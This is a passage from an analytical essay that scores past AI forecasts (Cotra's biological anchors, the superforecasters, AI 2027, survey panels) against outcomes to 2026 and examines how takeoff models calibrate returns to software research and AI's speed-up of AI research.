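| Most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion | $38 million | About $400 million |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
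| Largest run in 2025 (product of the two) | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 to 2.3 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (images only) | About 0.6 years (language models) |

The superforecasters' forecasts of chip prices look surprisingly good. Grok 4 seems to have got only a fifth to a third of the 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in Cotra's revised 2022 forecast. The comparison published in 2023 had concluded, from an Epoch AI estimate of price-performance at the time, that Cotra's revised figure was bound to prove more accurate than the tournament's.

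Cotra had three reasons for that revision. Nvidia's A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used as a reference, big companies paid a half to a third of the public rental price, and chips were achieving about half of their rated speed instead of a third. Together, these multiply to roughly a factor of ten. The tournament asked about the retail price of a chip at its release, so its forecasters had no reason to include company discounts. Part of their apparent success may therefore come from answering a different question. Some of them also used outdated data and unknowingly predicted future prices higher than those already available.

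The superforecasters expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, which gives an 8.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over five years. The usual estimate for language models is 243-fold, so their forecast was too low by 1.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.6 to 2.0 for Cotra's. Their question was easier, though, because the tournament asked only about classifying ImageNet photographs, not about progress towards a transformative model. Even on ImageNet, they expected slower progress than the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had already measured.

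### Putting their answers into Cotra's model

The comparison also includes a run of Cotra's model with the tournament's answers in place of her inputs. This run keeps her distribution for the training requirement, because the tournament hadn't asked about it. The table gives the resulting chance that training transformative AI is affordable by each date. The aggressive and conservative rows use the ends of a 90% confidence interval around the superforecasters' medians.

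| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2052 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

This forecast moved Cotra's date almost 40 years later, which was the wrong direction, at least judging by the inputs up to 2025. Even its aggressive inputs made transformative AI by 2050 less likely than Cotra's did. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken it as a correction to Cotra, because it used the judgement of people with strong track records and included a range of uncertainty.

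The biggest cause of the delay in the superforecasters' forecast was the slower growth in spending they expected after 2025. That expectation is still mostly untested, though the record cost of a training run did not rise in the first half of 2026. But any further growth starts from a level about ten times higher than they expected, which affects any near-term forecast date.

The superforecasters themselves gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The tournament defined transformative AI as growth that takes world output more than 15% above its previous record in a single year. That is a demanding test, but the gap is so big that most of them must have doubted Cotra's training requirements, or the whole approach, as well as her inputs. It's hard to know how firmly they held these views, because about 26% gave artificial general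 intelligence at least even odds by 2070, yet 38% agreed with a statement that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

The tournament experts' inputs were about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were. Their median answers still produced dates similar to the superforecasters', although their most aggressive inputs gave a 51% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Too few of the experts who answered these questions worked on AI to form a separate group.

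### How the tournament scored on AI abilities

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on each of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
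| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%. The four failures are related, because general progress in language models would raise all four results together. Someone who misjudged that trend would have done badly on every question.

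The superforecasters and the experts both expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, so neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

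Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

### Which trend line?

A forecaster could also have predicted the size of the largest training run by extending a trend line, but the result depended on which trend they chose. OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, an influential 2018 blog post, found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, five more years of growth at that rate would have produced a run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, that run would have cost nearly $50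 billion.

In a 2022 paper, also called *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the trend OpenAI had reported couldn't continue. At that rate, a single training run would have cost more than US GDP within a few years. They expected growth in compute to slow and progress to depend more on efficient algorithms. They were right that the OpenAI trend would fail, but compute still grew four- to fivefold a year until 2025. The paper doesn't give a single number for 2025 to compare with the outcome.

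In 2022, Epoch AI studied training compute across more models than OpenAI had and found a doubling time of about six months. Extending that trend from GPT-3 gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, very near the outcome. But Epoch also fitted a separate line to the largest models since 2015, which doubled only about every ten months. A forecaster trying to predict the largest training run might well have preferred that line, which gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

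| Forecast | Growth per year | Largest run in 2025 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend | 11.5-fold | 6 × 10²⁸ | −2.1 OOMs |
| Cotra (2020) | 2.9-fold | 4 × 10²⁶ | +0.1 |
| Epoch AI's 2022 trend, all models | 4-fold | 3 × 10²⁶ | +0.2 |
| Epoch AI's 2022 trend, largest models | 2.3-fold | 2 × 10²⁵ | +1.4 |
| Superforecasters (2022) | 1.3-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | +1.2 |

(A positive error means that the outcome was above the forecast.)

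Cotra's forecast was the closest, but the difference in accuracy between it and Epoch AI's six-month trend is smaller than the uncertainty about Grok 4's training compute. If xAI's chips ran at a third of their rated speed, the run used 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the trend was closer. Extrapolating the trend also required no estimates of spending or chip prices. Cotra got both wrong, but the errors cancelled. Her method could also be used to estimate the run's cost and explain why growth might slow, which the trend alone could not.

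### Forecasts made closer to the time

Some later forecasters had much more evidence and only had to look a year or two ahead. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), and put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

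That percentage depends on how the predictions are weighted. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, first averaged the results within each category and then combined the categories. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern compute, which was mostly on pace. The group didn't want compute to dominate because it is most uncertain about what abilities a given amount of compute will produce. Cotra's record is similar, with a good forecast of compute and much more doubt about what it would achieve.

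The individual results were mixed. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' central model and 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

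A larger group made predictions about 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI analysed the results and describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert reference = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
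| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

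These are good forecasts of ability, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was the worst of the financial and technical ones, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, but it grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI calculates that, with this assumption, a correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have raised the forecast to at most $19.2 billion.

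Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Cotra came third, which is evidence of her skill as a forecaster but not evidence for the biological anchors model, because the model doesn't predict benchmark scores.

Forecasts that ran into 2026 were mostly too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members of the same forecasting panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panel members expected METR's 80% time horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026, but AI reached that level in April.

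The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd's scoring relies heavily on mathematics, programming and revenue. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by this point. So his finding that people underestimated AI applies to its test results and revenue, but not to its effect on the wider economy.

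His verdict is also consistent with progress having been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario was one of the most aggressive published forecasts, so progress could fall behind it and still be faster than nearly everyone else expected. It also described the outcome its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. By mid-2026 they had raised their estimate of the actual pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's.

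In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up the company's progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. Even their most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months before the November update, had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. METR's assessment is very uncertain, so the surprise may shrink, but the change since February shows how quickly a grade based on one year of data can go out of date.

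### Why the errors went in different directions

Cotra's model was more accurate than the superforecasters on the cost and size of the largest training run. It was slightly less accurate than they were on algorithms, probably less accurate on chip prices, and about as accurate as the best trend line on total compute. Neither Cotra nor Davidson predicted benchmark results, so they can't be scored on abilities. Yudkowsky, who expected AI earlier than Cotra did, gave too few numbers to include in the comparison. The people who did predict abilities were most accurate when they assumed that recent progress would continue at the same rate.

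Superforecasters tend to start from how things are and require strong evidence before predicting a big change. This works well on most questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says its simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a forecast that assumed no change for two years would be too low by a factor of about 16.

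Todd describes a milder version of the same mistake. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between. That is a sensible way to handle two possibilities, but the forecasts will be too low if the faster trend continues.

People who reasoned from the importance of AI often made the opposite error. Cotra based the forecast of a $1 billion training run on what companies could pay and what they stood to gain. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review whose authors grade their own predictions, records the same mistake. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, and in 2024 they marked the prediction as a miss. They now describe it as "overtaken by events", although no publicly known final training run had cost that much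 by mid-2026. The AI Digest respondents likewise expected public concern to jump because they thought AI's effects would be hard to ignore.

AI company leaders were also too optimistic, but only slightly. According to Todd, anyone could have forecast quite well by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months. The leaders could see unreleased models and their own spending plans, which may explain some of their accuracy. The tournament's forecasters, by contrast, had to guess the cost of a model that OpenAI was keeping secret.

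Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated algorithmic progress. They predicted slower progress than the measured ImageNet trend, which was much slower than the usual estimate for language models.

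## How are takeoff parameters calibrated now?

To forecast takeoff, a modeller has to explain why algorithms improve, because the forecast covers a period when AI systems do the research themselves, whereas a timeline model can just extend the past trend. When algorithms improve faster than expected, the takeoff modeller therefore has to decide why, as well as enter a higher growth rate. Explanations that fit past progress equally well can lead to very different takeoff forecasts.

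### When the output becomes an input

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort. It is often below 1, because a bigger research field gets less out of each extra person. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better.

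If effort grows steadily for long enough, efficiency also grows steadily, at λ/β times the rate. That ratio is *r*, the returns to software research. In yearly multiples,

yearly growth in efficiency = (yearly growth in research input)^r

While people do the research, *r* only describes how progress responds to hiring and spending. Once AI does the research, better algorithms also increase the research effort. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, even without new chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

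The next table shows how much this matters if AI does all the research, λ is 0.4 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7% longer | 7.0 years |
| 1 | The same | 5.0 years |
| 1.25 | 5% shorter | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 2.7 | 16% shorter | 2.6 years |

In the early years, progress is similar for values of *r* just below and just above 1, but the paths diverge later. If algorithms can improve that far, a second 1,000-fold gain would take another 14 years at *r* = 0.8 and just over two years at *r* = 1.25.

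Besides *r*, a takeoff model needs the growth rate of research input before AI contributes much, which sets the loop's starting speed. It also needs the effective FLOP gap, which determines how long AI spends doing part of the work before it does all of it. Research also depends on experiments, which require chips, so the model needs a rule for how far extra AI labour can make up for a chip shortage.

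### One measurement, two unknowns

Researchers estimate *r* indirectly, by dividing the rate at which algorithms improved by the rate at which research input grew, both on a logarithmic scale. The table gives *r* for three of the measured rates of algorithmic progress: 1.57-fold a year from experiments on small models, the usual threefold a year for pre-training, and sixfold a year from combined benchmarks.

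| Yearly growth in research input | r at 1.57-fold progress | r at 3-fold progress | r at 6-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19-fold | 2.6 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 2.4-fold | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 4-fold | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Even if threefold progress is exactly right, *r* could be well above or somewhat below 1, depending on how fast research input grew.

The top row is the input growth in the original online version of Davidson's model, before investment surges. With *r* at 1.25, that growth produces algorithmic progress of only 1.24-fold a year. When John Crox updated the model to threefold progress in 2025, keeping the old input growth would have required an *r* above 6, and AI would have improved explosively as soon as it took over the research. He instead kept *r* at 1.25 and raised input growth to 2.4-fold.

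That was the more believable choice, since AI companies had been hiring and buying chips rapidly. But Crox chose 2.4 because it gives threefold progress when *r* is 1.25. He didn't get it by counting researchers or chips, so it isn't evidence that *r* is 1.25.

Separate assumptions in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) give the number some support. The model assumes that the research workforce doubles every year until 2029 and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year. Research input then grows about 2.4-fold a year if the two are weighted at the middle of the paper's range for their relative importance. The model also assumes fivefold software progress a year, which would make *r* about 1.8.

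OpenAI's budget suggests similar growth. Its research and development compute budget was projected to rise from $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025, which would buy roughly 2.7 times as much compute after accounting for cheaper computation. This estimate covers only one company in one year and doesn't include staff.

(The formula for *r* also assumes that growth has settled down, which may not be true. If input growth jumped from 1.19-fold to 2.4-fold, with λ at 0.4 and *r* at 1.25, software growth would need about five years to get halfway to its new rate. An *r* calculated during those years would be too low.)

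### Where GATE gets its values

*GATE* (2025) is Epoch AI's model of how investment in AI could automate work and change the world economy. Its figures for the returns to software research come from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, whose best data came from the chess program Stockfish. For human labour on Stockfish, λ was about 0.4. Across several kinds of software, including chess and computer vision, *r* was around 1.25, so GATE sets β to 0.4/1.25 = 0.32.

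GATE measures research input in dollars, however, and a bigger budget does not buy proportionally more research labour. GATE therefore multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to get an exponent of 0.14 for dollars, which makes the returns 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44. The gap between 0.44 and Davidson's 1.25 comes mainly from the unit of input, so it is not good evidence that the two models differ on whether a software explosion is possible.

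GATE isn't designed to answer that question. It has no separate input for AI researchers, so AI speeds up software research mainly by making the economy richer, which leaves more to spend on that research.

Software progress in GATE starts at a continuously compounded rate of 70% a year, or about twofold annually, which is slower than the usual estimate. The rate then falls as algorithms approach a ceiling, similar to Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress. The default ceiling is 10,000 times 2025 efficiency in GATE's parameter table, but 100,000 times in its explanation of the parameter. If efficiency tripled every year without slowing, it would reach the lower ceiling in a little over eight years.

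The underestimate of algorithmic progress may also affect GATE's training requirement. GATE uses 10^36.5 FLOP, which it describes as a rough central estimate from Cotra's report. Cotra's figure assumes the algorithms of 2020, but GATE measures efficiency from the start of 2025, and its explanation mentions no conversion. If algorithms became 243 times as efficient in between, as the measured rate implies, 10^36.5 FLOP in Cotra's units is about 10^34.1 in GATE's. Skipping the conversion would then overstate the requirement by 2.4 OOMs, compared with less than one at the slower rate Cotra expected.

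GATE puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10.8 OOMs below the training requirement. It sets the effective FLOP gap to a share of that distance, 0.55 by default, so going from the first new automation to full automation takes about 5.9 OOMs. The reasoning behind 0.55 is loose. Some studies expect AI to automate a good deal of work within a decade, and a decade of growth adds about 5 OOMs of compute, so GATE starts the gap about 5 OOMs above the runs of 2025.

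In GATE, extra run-time compute can make up for part of a shortfall in training compute. Every 2 extra orders of magnitude (OOMs) of run-time compute can replace 1 OOM of training compute, up to 5 OOMs of run-time compute. At that limit, a model can match one trained with about 300 times as much compute, but each task costs much more to run.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built a more detailed model of the research process. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The last is superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task.

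This model calculates research output by multiplying the number of experiments a company completes by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. The number of experiments depends on coding labour and chips. The median human researcher is assigned a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile 3.7, so the better researcher makes 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they exceed.

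That gives the model its own version of the threshold at *r* = 1. Suppose each doubling of effective compute produces *m* doublings of research taste. If *m* is larger than β, better taste alone keeps progress accelerating. With Eli Lifland's parameter values for the December version, this happens in 38% of simulations. Many of the others still reach superintelligence, and in the median simulation it takes five years after the Automated Coder.

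There is very little data on taste, and one source was a survey with 12 answers. Lifland's central estimate of how fast AI's taste improves was 2.1 until 2026, when he raised it to 2.3 because of a forthcoming evaluation by a group called P-Zero Research. Daniel Kokotajlo was already using 3.

The December version extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. The result depended heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. METR points out that changing this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project accepts that the method has serious weaknesses, including that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

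In an update later in 2026, the group added two other ways to set the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident.

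I put less weight on that agreement because the forecasters chose each method's parameters by judgement, and they acknowledge that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen results from a simplified uplift model.

The update also corrected two parts of the model that affect takeoff. In the earlier version, a better algorithm improved the leading AI immediately, but now developers have to train a model with it first, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The earlier version also assumed that AI wasn't yet affecting the speed of software progress, which the group no longer thinks is true.

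### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote a version with eight to see whether its conclusions depend on the detail. Software efficiency S grows according to

growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of them doubles the labour on each of the rest. The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%.

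In the model, β is between 0.3 and 1, and α and ζ add up to between 0.8 and 1. If labour and compute grow together, *r* is therefore between 0.8 and 3.3. Kwa describes the parameter values as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". The median simulation passes 99% automation of AI research in 2032.

The table compares these assumptions with Davidson's. The effective FLOP gaps for GATE and METR are conversions from the parameters each model uses.

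| | Davidson (2023) | GATE | METR's simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (r) | 1.25 | 1.25 for labour, 0.44 for dollars | 0.8 to 3.3 for labour and compute together |
| Software progress at the start | 1.24-fold a year (online version) | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs, from 20% to 100% of all tasks | 5.9 OOMs, from 10% to 100% of all tasks | 3.9 to 10.9 OOMs, from 20% to 99% of AI research |
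| AI labour in software research | Yes | Only through bigger budgets | Yes, but people always do some |

The starting rate of software progress has risen a lot since 2023. The effective FLOP gap hasn't narrowed, either between models or within them.

### Can more AI researchers make up for too few chips?

Economists use a parameter ρ to describe how much the tasks that people still do hold back total output. The more negative it is, the less an abundance of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. If AI does a share *x* of tasks with unlimited labour and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of

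1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

If AI automates half the tasks, Davidson's exponent of 3 (equivalent to ρ = −0.5) gives an eightfold speed-up. The AI Futures Model uses ρ = −2 for coding, which gives a factor of 2.8. METR's simple model allows no substitution between tasks and gives a factor of 2. The same observed speed-up would therefore imply quite different shares of automated tasks in the three models.

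A shortage of chips could also slow progress, because a company running a million AI researchers could still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR's simple model treats labour and compute as partial substitutes at every scale, in the form economists call Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0). Oddly, this form implies that unlimited compute would give unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Lifland avoided it for that reason, and the AI Futures Model uses a ρ of about −0.15 instead.

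Kwa replies that the consequence isn't so absurd, because a company with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within weeks. He also argues that the choice hardly affects the results, since the ratio of labour to compute changes by only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters.

For takeoff, the relative weights of labour and compute matter more than this choice. Kwa assumes labour accounts for 12% to 35% of their combined effect. If only labour grows, the returns are α/β, which ranges from 0.1 to 1.2 across his assumptions and is mostly below 1. So a model can have an *r* well above 1 when labour and chips grow together, and still have no software explosion when chips are fixed.

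Estimates of *r* from past data can't resolve this. Between 2020 and 2025, AI companies added researchers and chips at the same time, so a high *r* could reflect either. Crox's 2.4-fold input growth includes growth in both. An estimate that attributes all the progress to researchers will be too high for a period in which only the number of AI researchers grows. In the extreme case of a company with unlimited coding labour and no extra chips, the AI Futures Model's 90% interval for the research speedup is twofold to 201-fold.

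### What the years before 2025 can tell us

Data from 2020 to 2025 help calibrate the speed at which takeoff starts. They rule out Davidson's original figure for growth in research input, unless *r* is implausibly high or algorithms improved much more slowly than most studies found. They also give a wide range for algorithmic progress, and people can keep measuring both quantities.

The same data contain almost no information about what happens when AI does most of the research. If AI could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024, as Crox guessed, Davidson's formula implies that it sped up research by 3% to 8%. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models has a 95% interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, which is too wide to detect a speedup of that size. Kwa says he would like to backtest his model on earlier years, but that this probably isn't feasible because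 AI automated so little research before 2025.

Even a good estimate of *r* for human researchers might not apply later. AI researchers could be better at some parts of the work than others, and new ideas could get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. We can't learn about either effect from the chess data behind GATE's value, because people developed Stockfish.

The effective FLOP gap is also hard to estimate, because it depends on knowing what share of tasks AI can do at several levels of effective compute. By the end of 2025, the evidence covered only levels at which AI could do a small share of tasks, and there a gap of 4 orders of magnitude can look much the same as a gap of 8.

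These are also the parameters that matter most in Kwa's model. In his sensitivity analysis, the two that delay 99% automation the most are β, which sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and how much extra efficiency it takes to automate more tasks. He assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes an efficiency gain of 4.5 to 67 times. The other parameters have modest effects.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

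By 2026 AI was doing enough research that people tried to measure its contribution. Their estimates vary partly because they measure different things. The AI Futures Project collected the first four. The last two come from METR's assessment of Anthropic and the forecasters' reading of that assessment, and they cover Anthropic's overall progress.

| Evidence | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
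| METR study of software developers | Coding | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff survey, September 2025 | Coding, median among 30 heavy users of its coding tool | 1.25 |
| Private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt | All AI research labour | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Coding, average (geometric mean) | 4 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, October 2026 | Progress in capabilities, compared with 2024–2025 | 2 (1.3 to 3) |
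| Forecasters' inference from that assessment, November 2026 | AI's contribution to the company's progress | 1.7 |

METR thought its developer study understated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The staff surveys probably overstate it. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, since one reports the median for a selected group and the other reports an average.

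The AI Futures Project uses these numbers in a very simple forecast. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that 0 means no help, and assumes the remainder keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

With the same doubling time, it would take 44 months starting from an uplift of 1.04 instead, and 13 months from the surveyed value of 4. The disagreement about today's uplift therefore moves the forecast date of the Automated Coder by about two and a half years, which is still a big improvement on a parameter that could move the date by two decades.

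The doubling time is less certain than the level. A rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months implies a doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview, the model staff used in the later survey, was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then moved to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

These measurements can also be used to test assumptions that earlier data couldn't. In Kwa's model, doubling the effective labour of researchers speeds up software progress by only 7% to 27%, because progress depends mostly on compute. AI would have to make researchers at least four and a half times as productive to speed it up 1.7-fold through labour alone. If the inference from METR's assessment is right, either AI was helping Anthropic's researchers more than nearly all of the direct estimates suggest,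 or labour matters more than Kwa assumed. AI might also be improving the choice of experiments, which his model doesn't treat separately.

The discrepancy could equally come from an error in METR's estimate. The low end of METR's range is a 1.3-fold speed-up, which an uplift of about 2 would be enough to produce under the highest weight on labour that Kwa allows. Because the estimate is so uncertain, the discrepancy is a reason to re-examine the weight on labour but not yet to reject it.

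There are also early measurements of research taste. The AI Futures Project reports that, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But much of research consists of choosing what to try before anyone can check whether the choice was good, and models did worse on that kind of judgement in METR's November tests.

AI's help also changes how we should calculate *r*. If companies' own research input grows 2.4-fold in a year and AI's contribution multiplies the effective total by another 1.7, research input grows about 4.1-fold. *r* is then 0.8 if algorithms improved threefold that year, and 1.1 if they improved fivefold. Leaving out AI's contribution would give 1.25 and 1.8 instead, and would count AI's help twice, once in the higher *r* and again when the model adds AI researchers.

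None of the 2026 measurements isolates what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year while AI took on more of its research, so faster progress at the company could come from either the added compute or the AI's work.

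## Which changes to calibration does the record justify?

The record from 2020 to 2025 is a good reason to replace Cotra's and Davidson's rates of algorithmic progress with faster ones. It's less clear how forecasters should change the way they choose future estimates. Critics have suggested several changes of method, but most would have made the old forecasts wider or easier to check without moving the central dates much.

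### Ranges instead of single growth rates

Cotra's model uses one fixed halving time for each anchor's compute requirement and one fixed doubling time for FLOP per dollar. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) argued that both times should be distributions that change over time.

Suppose Cotra had kept her forecast of 4 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP for 2025 but allowed the algorithmic halving time to range from 8 months to 3.5 years. Her own slowest rate was 3.5 years, and 8 months was defensible in 2020 because Hernandez and Brown had reported a six-month halving time for translation.

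| Halving time | Algorithmic gain, 2020 to 2025 | Effective compute in 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years (Cotra's slowest) | 2.7-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 years (Cotra's fastest) | 5.7-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 18 months | 10-fold | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 year | 32-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 8 months | 181-fold | 7.2 × 10²⁸ |

The two ends of the range differ 67-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, while Cotra's own rates differ only about twofold. If we treat the range as a 90% interval, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle value is a halving every 18 months. A gain at least as large as the usual estimate of 243-fold would then have about a 4% chance. The largest training run of 2025 would have had about a one-in-four chance of passing the lifetime anchor's median requirement. With Cotra's fixed inputs, that doesn't happen until around 2028.

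With a range, readers would have known that the 2020s might be eventful, but its centre would still have been 1.4 orders of magnitude too low. The range would also have made little difference to the later dates unless Cotra had loosened her caps on algorithmic progress.

Hobbhahn didn't add distributions to the model either, but his best-guess values moved the median from 2052 to 2036. He used an algorithmic halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, doubled the weight of the lifetime anchor, and assumed a network with about a third of the brain's computation instead of ten times the brain's. His halving times imply a 9- to 14-fold algorithmic gain by 2025, which is still 1.2 to 1.4 OOMs short. He also assumed slower improvement in chip prices, which turned out to be the wrong direction.

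Later models mostly use ranges for their inputs. Davidson drew his inputs at random in 2023, and the AI Futures Project does the same now. But METR's simple model still starts software progress at a single value, fivefold a year, although Thomas Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind timelines. The model also uses fixed paths for growth in compute and the research workforce. Varying these inputs would be an easy improvement.

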